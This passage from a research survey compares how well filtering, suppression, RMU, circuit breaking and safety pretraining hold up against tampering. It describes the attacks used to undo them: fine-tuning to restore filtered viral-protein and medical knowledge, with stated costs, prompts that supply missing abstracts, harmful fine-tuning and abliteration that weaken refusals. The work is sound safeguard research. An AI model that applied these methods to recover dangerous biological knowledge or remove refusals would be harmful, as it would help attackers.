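| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The $79 figure is for the most expensive case. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, which cost roughly $16 to $23. Costs also varied between groups of viruses. In the 650-million-parameter model, performance recovered much sooner on proteins from viruses that infect humans than on proteins from viruses that infect bacteria.

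Larger models learned faster during the attack, but they also had more to catch up on, which outweighed their faster learning. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would raise it to only about $8,000.

Restoring the models' lost performance on viral proteins slightly worsened their predictions for other proteins, but the loss was much smaller than the gain and would hardly matter to an attacker.

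Fine-tuning on permitted data also undid part of the filter's effect. The team trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered model still trailed it. Training on Wikipedia articles had no such effect on O'Brien and colleagues' models, perhaps because predicting mutation effects is partly a general skill, while answering a virology quiz requires particular facts.

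Black and colleagues, cited by Maiwald and colleagues, also improved some potentially dangerous abilities of a released genome model, Evo 2, by fine-tuning it on viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability they restored.

### Training against the removed material

Glarou and Jaggi designed DETER to make the effects of filtering last longer by adding suppression, which trains a model against some of the removed documents. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on similar papers.

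| Parameters | Document filtering | Placeholders for medical tokens | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovery took about 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with document filtering alone, but this was still only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the number used in pretraining. DETER's advantage grew with model size. However, Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and stricter token filtering in the largest models, so the last two rows differ in more than size.

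Before the attack, the 521-million-parameter model treated with RMU did slightly worse on medical questions than the DETER model, but it needed only a tenth as many tokens to recover. Similarly, Glarou and Jaggi tried letting ordinary training and suppression share the running averages that guide each update. This made suppression appear much stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of the attack.

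Starting suppression later made it harder to undo but did more damage to performance on biology questions. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting after 60% of pretraining raised the advantage over filtering from 13.5 times to 16 times. Loss on biology questions was 1.02 higher than in an unfiltered model, compared with 0.70 higher when suppression began at the start of pretraining.

"Recovery" here means only catching up in loss on medical papers. The filtered model did this after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel and too little text to learn medicine from. It may have picked up how medical papers are written, which would lower its loss on other papers without teaching it much about disease. Results on medical exam questions give some support for this. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest sizes to 0.08% of pretraining, well past the point of recovery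 on papers, and the DETER models still did worse on these questions than the filtered models, though no longer worse than the placeholder models.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The results vary by a factor of almost a thousand when expressed as a share of pretraining.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Further training | Share of pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology | Scores on biology questions during the attack | 305 million tokens, when the attack ended | 0.055% |
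| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | Training needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on viral sequences | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | Up to 0.44% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | Training needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, DETER | The same | 2.09 million tokens | 0.010% |

We can't conclude from this table that O'Brien and colleagues' filter is much stronger than DETER, because the two studies used different tests and attacks. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well theirs predicted text of the same kind as the attack documents, an ability that is easier to restore. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that restored each model fastest, whereas O'Brien and colleagues averaged four runs. They warn that their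 attacks give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

In Rathi and Radford's experiment, RMU was easier to undo than document filtering. It looks slightly harder to undo in Glarou and Jaggi's table because they applied RMU to a model trained on filtered documents, so their figure includes the protection from both.

The findings also differ on the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to recover the removed knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share. Much of this difference may arise because Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on about 315 billion tokens.

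In Glarou and Jaggi's placeholder models, the number of tokens needed for recovery rose from 0.16 million in the smallest model to 0.23 million in the largest. But pretraining grew from about 2.3 billion tokens to 20.6 billion, so the tokens needed for recovery fell from 0.007% of pretraining to 0.001%. The same results could therefore support the claim that larger models need more data to recover the knowledge, or that they need less relative to pretraining.

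The rise in the protein study is also less certain for the largest model, which needed more computation than the 650-million-parameter model but may not have needed more tokens. The largest model has 3 billion parameters and uses 4.1 times as much computation per token. Dividing its 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives a range of 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should care more about the total cost of restoring removed knowledge than about the share. But the total cost depends on how hard the attacker tries, too, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists testing under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem in the field.

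### Giving the model the missing page

An attacker may not have to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was supposed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for a non-expert who could read the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped them from giving the right answer when the prompt included the abstract. It also made them more resistant to prompts full of worked examples. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

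A model with web search can look up knowledge that was filtered out of its training data, so filtering protects least when that knowledge is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could run the same search, so the model may add little. That is reasonable if the user's main difficulty is finding the page, but a model that explains the page could help a great deal if the user would struggle to understand it.

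The test can't show how much a filtered model would help with harder material, because its questions were meant to be easy for anyone who had the abstract. It shows that the model can read a short passage, which is a different task from combining dozens of papers in a subject it has never studied. Rathi and Radford's small models repeated medical terms from a question but almost always used them wrongly, which suggests that missing background can matter even when a model is given some of the words. A stronger model might do better, but nobody has tested this at the scale of current systems.

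A company that keeps its model's weights private could benefit from this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what users connect to it.

### How durable are rewriting and annotation?

Tests of rewriting have measured whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests, not whether it regains lost facts. Shang and colleagues compared the released Safety Pretraining model, whose training text included rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags, with an ordinary model given the same instruction tuning and refusal training. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, the Safety Pretraining model's average attack success rate rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, while the ordinary model's rose from 2.58% to 14.16%.

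In Maini and colleagues' own experiments, the rates after such fine-tuning were 23.0% and 38.8%. Safety pretraining did better in both comparisons, but by very different amounts.

Some of the difference in Shang and colleagues' test may be due to the models' general ability. The Safety Pretraining model averaged only 27.4% on four general tests, compared with 48.0% for the ordinary model. On one of them, MMLU, it scored 26.6%, where guessing gives 25%. A model this weak may fail to carry out a harmful request even when it doesn't refuse. The two models came from different teams, so rewriting may not be what made the Safety Pretraining model weaker.

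Deliberate attacks do more damage. Shang and colleagues replaced some of the mathematics examples with harmful questions and answers, then tested the models on new harmful questions. With 40% harmful examples, the Safety Pretraining model complied 40.8% of the time, about as often as the ordinary model did with none (38.4%). Rewriting and the other treatments therefore seem to slow such an attack, though they did little in Li and colleagues' test, where all the training examples were harmful.

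Some of this durability can pass to another model. Shang and colleagues trained an ordinary model to write responses while the Safety Pretraining model corrected its predictions token by token. It averaged 48.2% on the general tests, and its attack success rate was 5.2% after the mathematics training. But once a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, it did no better than a model with ordinary refusal training.

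Attackers can also edit a model's weights directly to weaken its refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models trained with a combination of rewrites, refusals and tags best kept their refusals after such an edit.

Annotation leaves the knowledge in the model, so an attacker only has to undo the behaviour attached to the label. There is little evidence on how hard that is. Li and colleagues' safety verdicts withstood harmful fine-tuning only with precautions that an attacker with the weights can skip. Korbak and colleagues tested their "good" and "bad" labels with hostile prompts but not with further training by an attacker.

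None of these studies measured how much training it takes to restore a fact that a rewrite left out, such as the place and date of the Duluth lynchings. The results for filtering are probably the best guide, because a model can't learn an omitted fact from a deleted page or a rewritten one. No comparable test exists for commentary that corrects a text claim by claim, as the Munich edition of *Mein Kampf* does. Before testing how long its effect lasts, researchers would have to show that a model learns the corrections.
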